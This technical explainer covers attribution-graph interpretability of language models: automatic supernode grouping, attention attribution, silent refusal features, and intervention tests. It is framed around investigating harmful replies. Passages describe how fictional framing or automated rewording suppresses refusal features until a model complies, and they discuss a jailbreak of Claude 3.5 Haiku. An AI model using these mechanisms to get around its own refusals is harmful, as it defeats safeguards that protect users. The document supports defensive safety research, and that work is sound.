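Birardi and Paulo report scores for one Neuronpedia diagram of how Gemma-2 completes a simple, already closely studied factual prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A human annotator had sorted 21 features into five supernodes. Counting only those features as explained, the diagram had a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The replacement score means that 70% of the influence on the output did not trace back to the prompt through the diagram.

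### Automatic grouping and labeling

Annotating a graph by hand takes one to two hours, according to Patel and colleagues. An investigator who traces several tokens and comparison prompts would soon need weeks, and might be tempted to group features to fit a favored explanation. Three projects from 2025 and 2026 automate the work.

Patel and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5 mini, to describe each feature from five example texts and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. The model then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or removes groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585.

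They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In another, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the group.

| Grouping | Picking the feature | Picking the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, 100 most influential features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
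| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The feature test favors the automatic method because the method forms its groups from the same kind of written description that the test uses. The two methods do about equally well on the text test, which is more independent. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the automatic method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known steps. The method ignores the layer and position of each feature and the edges between features, so it could also miss the difference between recognizing harm and refusing.

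*ADAG* groups nodes by what they do in the graph. For each node, it calculates how much every input token contributed to the node's activation and how much the node contributed to each candidate output token. It then groups nodes that are similar in both profiles. The published tests use neurons, but the method also applies to transcoder features.

A good grouping in *ADAG* has similar members, no single dominant group, and few pairs of members that push every candidate output in opposite directions. With 16 groups, such pairs made up 0.1% of all pairs, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method. For eight groups hand-selected by researchers, the automatic labels predicted input effects about as well as an expert's labels did (average correlation of 0.77, versus 0.78 for the expert's) and output effects better (0.81 versus 0.65). But the user has to choose the number of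 groups, and choosing fewer puts more distinct roles into the same group.

Birardi and Paulo use fixed rules, so an investigator can trace every assignment to a particular measurement. A language model writes four or five variations on the prompt, and the rules classify each feature by the words on which it is most active across them. For the Dallas prompt, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes, with a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. Both scores are well above those of the human diagram, but this grouping uses over 20 times as many features.

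They then tested whether the groups could change the model's answer. For prompts about the other 49 states, they suppressed the features for each prompt's state and its cities and amplified those from the Dallas graph. The automatic groups for Dallas redirected the answer to Austin in 40 cases, and the human groups in 38. Random features never succeeded, and the most influential features, chosen without regard to meaning, succeeded in at most 6.

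The human diagram redirected the answer almost as often as the automatic one, despite its much lower scores. A few well-chosen features can change an output without accounting for most of what produced it. With the automatic groups, swaps across all pairs of entities succeeded 78% of the time for book authors, 73% for state capitals, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters. Birardi and Paulo did not test how sensitive the groups are to the thresholds in their rules.

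### Checking a diagram of a harmful output

An investigator should report the replacement and completeness scores for the full graph, the pruned graph and the diagram. For the diagram, every feature outside its boxes counts as an error. If the replacement score is 0.60 for the full graph, 0.40 after pruning and 0.15 for the diagram, the diagram leaves out most of the explanation that the transcoders provided.

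It also helps to write down the proposed explanation as a chain of specific links before changing the threshold, for example from a phrase in the request to a feature for fiction, and then to the complying token. The investigator can then prune the graph again at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, and also try raising either the node or the edge threshold while lowering the other. If a link appears only at 0.95, it is too weak to be the main explanation. If looser pruning reveals another strong path to the same token, the diagram is missing a competing explanation.

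To check the omitted features, the investigator can build a second graph for a similar request that the model refused. Features that are about equally active in both cases may be safe to treat as uninteresting. Those that differ belong in the diagram, or in a list beside it, even if nobody can name them. A second analyst, or one of the automatic methods, can then group the same pruned graph without seeing the first set of labels. If the two groupings put a feature for recognizing harm in different groups, the investigator should show it separately.

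## Attention and inactive features, which the graph leaves out

An attribution graph with no error nodes and no pruning would show what information moved between tokens but still not why the model attended to those tokens. It would also leave out inactive features, even if the model complied because a refusal feature did not activate. Ameisen and colleagues list both omissions among the main limitations of their method.

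The replacement and completeness scores don't reflect either omission, because they only measure how influence divides among the nodes in the graph. Attention patterns are not nodes, and inactive features have no influence to count. A graph could therefore score 1 on both measures and still leave out the reason the model complied.

### Frozen attention

An attention head has two parts. The query-key (QK) circuit compares the residual stream at the current position (the query) with the residual stream at each position up to that point (the keys), and the resulting scores determine the attention weights. The output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head copies from the positions with large weights. The standard graph follows information through the OV circuit but treats the attention weights as constants. Hanna and Ameisen still built their graphs this way in 2026.

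A word that matters mainly through attention can look unimportant in the graph. When Anthropic's research model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had minimal influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended. For the same reason, pruning could remove a phrase in a harmful request that drew attention away from the dangerous part.

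Ameisen and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends, one sentence later, with a second "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". In the graph, features on the first "Sally" feed the logit both directly and through features that promote the same word. This explains the output only by the earlier appearance of "Sally". Researchers already knew of induction heads, which attend to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy it. "Sally" is the right word to copy because it followed the first "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt".

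The graph left out more of the computation for a multiple-choice question. The model had to pick the year World War II ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865, and it correctly answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature for tokens that follow the label "(b)", but did not show how the model recognized 1945 as correct. A graph of a wrong answer could look much the same. Ameisen and colleagues searched by hand and found three features that were active on correct options. Interventions confirmed that these features mattered, but the researchers had to guess how the model used them.

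### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to cover attention patterns. Their method breaks each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes the score of head $h$ as

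$$s^{(h)} = \sum_{i} \sum_{j} z_i\, z_j\, s_{i,j}^{(h)} + \text{bias terms}$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the query, $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the key, and the head's weights determine $s_{i,j}^{(h)}$. Suppose a feature at the second "Aunt" has an activation of 2, a feature at "Sally" has an activation of 3, and the head's weights give this pair a value of 0.5. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Kamath and colleagues add terms for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge, which tells an investigator which heads to examine.

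For the Aunt Sally text, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles specifically. Earlier heads had copied the information "the last token was Aunt" onto "Sally", which let the later heads match it as an aunt's name. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the key side of these later heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

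For the multiple-choice question, the heads tended to attend to options with active "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the model had to pick an option. Shifting those features to another option changed the model's answer. But Kamath and colleagues could trace the "correct answer" features only part of the way back, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to confirm or deny that a banana is yellow, or that it is red. In both cases, broadly similar features on "banana" fed the features that determined the answer. The answer depended on which heads carried the information, with one set doing so when the color matched and another when it did not. A standard graph adds up the contributions of all heads, so it cannot show this difference.

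The method has several costs:

- The number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. With 16 heads per layer and the option of bypassing each layer, five layers allow 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, sequences. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and traced edges only between adjacent layers.
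- Sparse autoencoders don't replace the MLP layers as transcoders do, so the edges that pass through MLPs are no longer linear. They may hold only for the exact prompt.
- With 100 active features at each position, every head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of tokens. A 50-token prompt has 1,275 pairs of tokens, which makes about 13 million feature pairs per head.
- The pairs explain a score, but attention weights also depend on the scores of competing positions. A position with a score of 3 gets 88% of the attention if its only rival scores 1, and 50% if the rival also scores 3. Investigators still have to look for important rivals by hand.

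### Later work on attention

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces the number of pairs of positions by training a model further to make its attention sparse. To account for 90% of the attribution, the sparse version of GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the ordinary one. However, the extra training changes the model, so a graph of the sparse version would not directly explain the original's output.

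In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a sparse replacement for a model's attention layers, called Lorsa, without changing the original model. They designed it to separate behaviors that the original model spreads across several heads. In Neuronpedia graphs that include attention nodes, each one is a Lorsa unit. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, clicking on a unit shows the query and key features that contributed most to its attention. This is the easiest way to examine attention in an open model, but Neuronpedia offers it for only one small model. Replacing attention also adds a source of error. Kamath and colleagues tried two other ways of approximating attention layers and abandoned both for the time being, because errors accumulated until error nodes dominated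 the graphs.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) compares inputs that differ in only one factor to look for the directions on which an attention head's queries and keys match. It checks the method on heads trained on an artificial task, where the correct directions are known.

Anthropic's own extension, described in *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), is an interactive tool that can attribute the attention between any two tokens in real time. The paper uses it to re-examine a head that selects multiple-choice answers. None of the texts on which the head was most active were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, whether a correct option, a sentiment label or the next speaker in a dialogue. This fits the objection in the LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain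 multiple choice* that correct-answer features cannot be the only mechanism. For example, if the options come before the question, the model cannot yet identify the correct one when it processes them.

Luger and colleagues also found that the attended word can be a poor guide to what a head responds to. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended strongly from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had copied features for Zambia. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Someone investigating an incident should therefore check which features are active at an attended token before dismissing it.

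Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary experiments that apply the method to one safety behavior. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement of harmful intent came before each question. In 93% of cases the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option, so the model usually still represented the correct answer. A refusal feature on the query side interacted with harm-detection features on the key side, which lowered the attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. A graph with frozen attention would have shown the model copying the wrong letter but not the refusal feature's effect on attention. The error terms also interacted with the refusal feature in ways that the researchers could not fully describe.

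### The "can't answer" circuit

Many harmful replies are failures to refuse, so an investigator needs to know why the refusal features were inactive. But a feature with zero activation has no outgoing edges, so it does not appear in the graph. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) reports that about 99% of transcoder features are inactive on any given prompt.

Anthropic's researchers found an example of this problem when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines questions it cannot answer. They asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, and the model apologized. The graph for the apology contained a group of "can't answer" features. This group is fed by features that are active in almost any conversation with a user, which suggests that declining is the default.

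When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". A standard graph for that answer would show how features for Jordan led to basketball, but not what had happened to the default "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues found the missing features by comparing the two prompts and looking at features active in at least one of them. The "can't answer" features were inactive or weaker in the Jordan prompt because features for known people and known answers suppressed them.

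Interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, and inhibiting them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made it express uncertainty. But the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism, because the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activations, and activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the Jordan question.

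The same circuit helps to explain a false answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some known-answer features were weakly active, perhaps because the model recognized the name, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers inhibited the known-answer features, the model eventually declined to answer. A standard graph of the false title could show why the model chose that title, but not why it answered instead of declining.

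*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2025) found similar directions for known and unknown entities in sparse autoencoders. These directions affected whether a chat model declined to answer, even though the autoencoders were trained on its base model. They also disrupted later attention heads that normally carry facts about the entity to the final token, so a suppressed feature and a change in attention can be parts of the same mechanism. A smaller experiment, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, amplified an open model's Jordan features on a prompt about Michael Batkin and raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%. Those features may promote "basketball" directly, so the result does not show that they suppressed anything.

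### Why a refusal feature is silent

Swain and Dutta distinguish features that the input does not drive from features that it drives but other active features hold down. The investigator can tell them apart by listing a feature's positive and negative inputs. Suppose a refusal feature becomes active when its total input exceeds 1:

| Input to the refusal feature | Refused prompt | Harmful reply, feature suppressed | Harmful reply, feature not driven |
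|---|---|---|---|
| Features for the dangerous subject | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Features for a request for instructions | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Features for fiction | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Activation | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |

The feature is absent from the graphs of both harmful replies, in one case because the model detected the subject but the fictional framing canceled the effect of detecting it, and in the other because the model barely detected the subject.

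Swain and Dutta looked for suppression by automatically rewording requests that a model had refused, without changing what they asked for, until the model complied. In Qwen3-8B, six of the ten safety features they list became less active after the rewording, and the suppression acting on those six rose to 1.9–3.3 times its earlier level. The other four became more active. Restoring any one feature to its earlier activation rarely brought back the refusal, so a single suppressed feature is unlikely to fully explain why the model complied.

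Their measurements are less direct than the table above. They calculate a feature's drive from the whole residual stream, which already includes the suppressing features' output. Their measure of suppression also omits effects that travel between tokens through attention heads.

Some transcoders keep only a fixed number of features active, so a feature can also become inactive when others overtake it, even if its own input stays the same. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied this in sparse autoencoders of three small models. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. An attribution graph leaves out these changes because it keeps the original set of active features.

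Li's alternative predicts every feature's new score and then selects the top features again. In one pair of autoencoders, this reduced the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. But the corrected activations predicted changes in the model's choice of verb form less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues had suggested searching for inactive features "one ablation away" from being active. Li's results suggest that such a search would return many features just below the cutoff, many of which might have little to do with the output.

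### Comparing the incident with a refused prompt

A pair of prompts narrows the search to features that changed between a refusal and the harmful reply. The investigator can proceed as follows:

1. Find a prompt that differs as little as possible from the one in the incident but that the model refuses. Sample several replies to check that it refuses reliably.
2. Run both prompts through the same transcoders and match up corresponding positions, such as the last word of the request and the line break before the reply.
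3. List the features that are active in only one prompt, and those whose activation changed substantially. The second group matters because many of the features in Swain and Dutta's experiments weakened without falling silent.
4. Add the missing refusal features to the incident's graph and calculate their incoming edges. Large negative edges identify possible suppressors.
5. Estimate what each missing feature would have contributed by using its activation in the refused prompt. If that activation was 2.8 and each unit raises the refusing logit by 0.5 relative to the complying one, the feature would have added 1.4 to the difference. This would have made refusal about four times as likely relative to compliance, before counting any effects through other features.

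The result depends heavily on the comparison prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compared a failed attack with an ordinary request for a recipe. The features that disappeared under the attack seemed to be mostly for generating recipes rather than for safety. That comparison shows how the attack changed the model's response to a harmless request but cannot identify the refusal features missing from a harmful reply.

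An investigator who compares the incident with a refused prompt assumes that the model refused for a reason that should also have applied in the incident. If the model refused because of one blunt word that wasn't in the incident's prompt, the features missing from the incident may only detect that word. Using several refused versions and keeping the features that recur makes this less likely. The investigator can also make the same change of wording to a harmless request. Features that become inactive there too are probably responding to the wording. The list of missing features will omit any refusal feature that was inactive in both the incident and the comparison, or that the transcoder never learned.

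The comparison can also point to attention. If the features for the dangerous subject are equally active in both prompts but their edges into the refusal feature are much weaker in the incident, the heads connecting them likely attended elsewhere. A change in normalization could also contribute. The investigator can compare those heads' recorded attention weights, then use QK attribution, if it is available for the model, to find out why they differ. Anthropic's graphs of a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku had both gaps, because refusal features failed to activate and a later refusal depended on attention.

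## Testing whether the original model works as the graph says

Even a complete graph with well-chosen supernodes may show steps that the original model did not take to reach the harmful token. The replacement and completeness scores don't measure this. To test mechanistic faithfulness, an investigator changes features in the original model and compares the effects with those the graph predicts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* sets the goal that perturbing the replacement model should have the same effect as perturbing the original.

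### How a transcoder can match an output by another route

Two computer programs can sort the same list correctly with different algorithms. Transcoders have less room to diverge, because they have to match the original's MLP output at every layer and not just the final answer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed that they can diverge anyway, using a network simple enough that its mechanism is fully known. The network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, with two neurons for each number:

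$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with a 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The new transcoder learned an extra feature that was active on this input and produced the whole output for it. The features for the first three numbers changed so that they were no longer active on it. The original network has nothing that corresponds to the extra feature, since it treats every number separately. The transcoder benefited from the extra feature because one active feature could replace three. The feature forms only if the training data repeat an input and the training penalizes active features.

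Something similar could happen with text that appears many times in a transcoder's training data, such as a widely copied jailbreak. A graph might then contain a single feature for the whole passage, making it look as if the model had memorized the passage when it was actually processing its parts.

Olah removed the extra feature by also training the transcoder to respond to small changes in its input the way the original layer does. Comparing the responses exactly takes a lot of computation, but using random directions gives an estimate with much less. The results are preliminary, and Olah doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, where some of a layer's responses to small changes are side effects of superposition.

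### Steps that cross-layer transcoders can skip

CLTs can diverge more from the original model because an early feature can write directly to the output of a much later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows the consequence in a small network with four true-or-false inputs. The network determines whether the first two inputs differ from each other and the last two also differ. Its first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and a single neuron in its second layer combines the two results.

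The CLT reproduced the output of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs. But when sparsity was weighted heavily enough in training, none of its second-layer features was active on any input. Instead, eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them matched the four inputs for which the answer is "true", one each, and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. A graph built from this CLT would show the inputs producing the comparisons and, separately, the inputs producing the answer. In the original network the answer depends on the comparisons, so the network can't compute it if the link between the layers is cut. PLTs trained on the same network recovered both steps, since their features cannot write to a later layer.

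The sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut because extra decoders are cheap. In the loss that Ameisen and colleagues use, the cost of a feature depends on the length of all its decoder vectors joined together. If a feature has $k$ decoders of length 1, the joined vector has length

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \cdots + 1^2} = \sqrt{k}$$

One feature that writes to nine layers therefore has a combined length of 3, while nine features that write to one layer each have a total length of 9. Designs that only limit the number of active features don't penalize additional decoders. Once an early feature is active, training therefore favors giving it another decoder over activating a new feature at a later layer.

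The evidence from language models is preliminary. In a CLT of GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas PLTs trained the same way had similar numbers in all layers. In CLT graphs of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, nearly all the positive contributions to the output came from features in the first two layers, while in PLT graphs they were spread fairly evenly across layers. Skipping steps would produce this pattern, but so would merging repeated features, which CLTs are designed to do.

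One difference between the PLT and CLT graphs is harder to explain as harmless merging. The Gemma model was completing a well-known software license where the next word was "sell". The PLT graph contained features for lists of present-tense verbs, which worked with features that promote "sell" and related words. The CLT graph had no counterpart to the verb-list features and traced the word mainly to early features for individual tokens, as if the model had memorized the license. The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 other texts with such lists and on none of 20 control texts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect in an invented license that the model could not have memorized.

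This suggests that the intermediate step is real, but nobody knows the model's true mechanism, and the PLTs could be the ones that misrepresent it. Depending on which kind of transcoder they use, investigators could reach opposite conclusions about whether a harmful reply came from memorized text or from a more general ability.

The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* gives a similar warning about another method, which extracts small circuits from models trained to have few nonzero weights. Optimizing only for small circuits and good task performance may, according to the post, produce misleading explanations.

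### Why investigators use cross-layer transcoders anyway

A PLT graph can also be misleading, by presenting one long-lived concept as many steps of reasoning. In many models the residual stream grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying information or later additions will drown it out. PLTs represent each round of amplification with a new feature. In the analogy about Copenhagen, the average path was 3.7 steps long in the PLT graph and 2.3 in the CLT graph.

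A long chain is also more likely to be missing a feature. If a transcoder has a 5% chance of missing the feature needed at each step, a seven-step chain has a 70% chance of being complete, compared with 95% for a single step. But collapsing the chain into one step hides intermediate steps, such as the reinforcement between Copenhagen and Denmark features. Ameisen and colleagues count this as unfaithfulness if the original model uses those steps.

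Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compared a CLT with a mechanism researchers had already worked out by other means. When GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", certain MLP neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire built a CLT graph for this prompt and checked the graph's most influential features across about 100 starting years.

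Many features were relevant, but they were less tidy than the neurons. One of the strongest promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote "62" even after 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11, like an entry in a lookup table. A third influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire had chosen the features from a single prompt and measured each one's direct effect in isolation, which could explain some of this untidiness. The CLT found useful parts of the mechanism without prior knowledge of where they were, but someone who had only this graph might not have recovered the general rule.

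### How an intervention works

An intervention on a single feature has four steps:

1. Run the original model on the incident's text and record its MLP outputs and feature activations.
2. Choose a feature $s$ at one token, and a multiplier $M$ for its activation.
3. Add the resulting change to the MLP output at the layer $\ell$ where the feature writes:

$$y^{\ell}_{\text{new}} = y^{\ell} + (M - 1)\, a_s\, W_{dec,s}^{\ell}$$

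4. Run the rest of the original model, and compare the later features and logits with those from the first run.

Setting $M = 0$ removes the feature's contribution, which researchers call ablation. Setting $M = -1$ negates the contribution, and setting $M = 2$ doubles it. Steering means using a multiplier other than 1 to push the model in some direction.

A CLT feature writes to many layers, so step 3 needs more care. Suppose a feature contributes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model the change at layer 2 is what causes the change at layer 3. Adding the feature's decoder vector at both layers would then count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues use two methods to avoid this:

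| | Constrained patching | Iterative patching |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs in the chosen range of layers | calculated once from the first run, then held fixed | recalculated layer by layer as the change spreads |
| Knock-on effects within the range | blocked | included, as the replacement model computes them |
| Layers after the range | original model runs on | original model runs on |
| Main weakness | misses effects within the range | errors build up from repeated encoding and decoding |

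Constrained patching is the better test of a graph because the original model produces all the knock-on effects. With iterative patching, the effects inside the range depend on the same transcoders that the investigator is testing. The *circuit-tracer* library of Hanna and colleagues uses iterative patching by default, so investigators have to select constrained patching explicitly.

### Choosing the layers and the attention setting

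In constrained patching, researchers must choose where the range ends. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" act mainly through other features in layer 13 and beyond. If the range ends before layer 13, those later features can respond to the change. Extending the range further fixes more of their output at the old values, so the measured effect shrinks. If the range covered every layer, the model would compute nothing in response to the change, so the experiment would not test how the model works.

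Ameisen and colleagues usually try many ranges and report the one with the largest effect. This helps to find where a feature acts, but it overstates the feature's typical effect. Suppose five ranges change the gap between two logits by 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. The largest effect is 0.9, but the average is 0.32. If a control feature reaches 0.8 at its best range, the 0.9 is weak evidence that the first feature is special. The investigator should either fix the range in advance or search for the best range for the controls too.

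The experimenter must also choose whether to freeze attention patterns during an intervention or let the model recompute them. Ameisen and colleagues kept them at their original values, which matches the assumption behind the graph. But changing a feature can alter where the model attends, as it did when a statement of harmful intent drew attention away from the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. An intervention with frozen attention tests the paths in the graph, but attention must be recomputed to show what the model would actually do. If ablating a feature changes the logit gap by 0.5 with frozen attention and by 3 with recomputed attention, most of the feature's effect comes through changes in attention patterns, which the graph leaves out.

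### What a confirmed edge proves

Suppose a graph contains a chain in which feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C raises the logit of the harmful token. If an investigator ablates A and finds that B weakens, the result does little to confirm the chain, because the experiment was almost certain to produce it.

The edge from A to B already equals A's activation multiplied by the effect of A's decoder on B's encoder. The experiment repeats much the same calculation when attention is frozen. If A supplies 0.6 of B's total input of 1.0, removing A leaves 0.4. Ameisen and colleagues note that such direct effects are guaranteed when the patching range ends at the layer where B reads. They would appear even if B corresponded to nothing the original model uses.

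The effect on C is the first test of the chain, because in the original model A can affect C through B only if the real MLP neurons respond to the change roughly as B's decoder implies. If B weakens but C and the harmful token stay the same, the chain is wrong or the model has another way of producing C. An incident report should therefore separate direct effects from knock-on effects, such as a change in C, and count only the knock-on effects as evidence for the mechanism.

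Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for adding 36 and 59 passed a test of this kind. The graph had one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Inhibiting the feature for numbers ending in 6 suppressed the later last-digit features but left the other path mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The graph had implied both effects on the paths, but not the exact wrong answer. The 8 in 98 looks like the result of adding 9 to 9, but by the same logic, inhibiting the feature for numbers ending in 9 should have given 92, and it gave 91.

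When a graph has parallel paths, checking for effects that should be absent is just as useful. For the sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, ablating either the Jordan features or the "sport" features strongly reduced the logit for "basketball" but affected the other group much less. This supported the claim that the two groups contribute separately.

### How well graphs predict the effects of interventions

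Ameisen and colleagues measured this on their 18-layer research model. For 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph, recorded how much every later feature changed, and compared the size of the change with the influence calculated from the graph. The average Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.72.

The result means that pairs with high influence usually showed large effects and few pairs contradicted the graph completely, not that the graph predicted 72% of effects correctly. The comparison covered only the rank of effects, not their size, and ignored whether they were positive or negative. It probably also included many direct effects, which are nearly guaranteed. Influence predicted how much an ablation would change the model's output better than direct edge weights or activations did.

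A second experiment compared the local replacement model with the original more directly. The researchers made the same change in both, with attention frozen, and compared the resulting changes in activations at each later layer. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized error was about 0.4. Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Both values would result if, for example, the original's activations changed by (10, 0) and the replacement's by (8, 6), because the squared error would be 40% of the squared length of the original's change.

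The match became much worse over later layers. The predicted direction of the changes gradually diverged from the actual direction, but their predicted size could become extremely inaccurate, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the local replacement model keeps normalization fixed, whereas the original model rescales its activations after a change. So a graph of a harmful output is more reliable for a link between neighboring layers than for a chain from early-layer features on the request to a refusal feature in a late layer.

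PLTs did about as well as CLTs on this test. Their directions were similarly accurate and their error one layer later was lower, but errors built up slightly faster over several layers in the largest PLTs. These averages don't suggest that skipped steps make CLTs less faithful overall, though a single graph could easily have a skipped step that doesn't show up in the averages.

The interventions in the published case studies look more successful than you would expect from these numbers. But they were also easier tests, because researchers usually changed several features at once, checked only the direction of the effect, and used the layer where the effect was largest.

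### Results from image generators

*DifFRACT* reports a larger test on a different kind of model, using 86 attribution graphs for FLUX.1, an image generator that processes the prompt and the picture in two connected streams. Each graph explains one feature's activation rather than a finished image. For each graph, the researchers took the 30 most influential features, ablated them one at a time in the original model, and measured the effect on the other 29.

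| Stream of the explained feature | Graphs | Mean Spearman correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 51 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Text | 35 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

The averages are close to or somewhat below the 0.72 for the language model, although the tests differ. The wide range matters more to an investigator, because a method with a good average can still produce a poor graph of one output. The graphs predicted the strongest effects best. Weaker links with about the same predicted influence could differ in actual effect by a factor of ten or more. The 86 graphs came from the paper's own case studies, so they are not a random sample.

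### Why setting a feature to zero is often not enough

If a graph is right about an important feature, removing the feature should noticeably change the output. But Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values before the model's prediction changed much. In the acronym example, they used a multiplier of −1 for most groups. The group for producing an "A" in the second position, which contained only one feature, needed −5 to show an effect.

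Their explanation is that the interventions capture only part of the mechanism. Other features may play the same role, the error nodes may carry some of the same information, and constrained patching may leave out some layers where the feature acts. Suppose a signal has a strength of 10 in the original model, but the chosen features carry only 4. Setting them to zero leaves 6, multiplying them by −1 leaves 2, and it takes a multiplier of −1.5 to cancel the signal.

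More generally, if the features carry a share $p$ of the signal, the multiplier that cancels it satisfies

$$pM + (1 - p) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 - M}$$

A multiplier of −1 corresponds to a share of 50%, and −5 to about 17%. These figures are rough because they assume that the rest of the signal stays the same and that the model responds in proportion. The features' share is smaller if the output changes before the signal reaches zero. If a graph's main features have to be steered to −5, the graph probably shows the right kind of signal but leaves most of it unexplained.

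Changing a feature's strength by a large amount can also put the model in a state that never occurs naturally, where the output changes because the computation has broken down. *DifFRACT* used multipliers between −15 and −80 in many of its image experiments. Results at such extreme values can show that a feature is useful for controlling the output, but they are weak evidence of how much it contributed at its normal strength.

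Setting the source's activation to zero is the natural first test because an edge weight measures what the target would lose if that happened. Some researchers instead replace the activation with its average value. This is a different test, and estimates made for one can predict the other poorly. In *FlyHack* (2026), a study of models of a fly's visual system, estimates of the effect of removing each connection had a Spearman correlation of only 0.13 with the effects of setting connections to their average values. Estimates designed for the average-value test reached 0.87.

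### Backup paths

A feature can also matter even if ablating it changes little. A previously inactive feature may compensate for the loss, or two active paths may each be strong enough to produce the output alone. Suppose the harmful token leads the refusing one by 2.0 logits. Ablating path P alone reduces the lead to 1.8, and ablating path Q alone reduces it to 1.7. If ablating both puts the refusing token ahead by 1.0, each path was a backup for the other, and an investigator who tested them only separately would wrongly dismiss both.

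*DifFRACT* found that, on prompts asking for a dog, combining two interventions produced a cat far more often than either did alone. Suppressing the dog features removed the dog in 29 of 36 images but produced a cat in only one. Another feature seemed to suppress the cat features, but reversing it alone never produced a cat. Combining the two interventions at lower strengths produced a cat in 36% of images. Because the strengths differed, the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

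### Choosing the control features

A successful intervention is weak evidence unless intervening on other features would have failed. Features with little influence are the weakest controls for this. When *DifFRACT* suppressed a feature for reflections, the reflection disappeared or weakened in 44 of 85 images. Suppressing two features with about 1% of its direct effect changed none of the images. This shows that a feature's influence matters, but not that the explanation built on the graph is correct.

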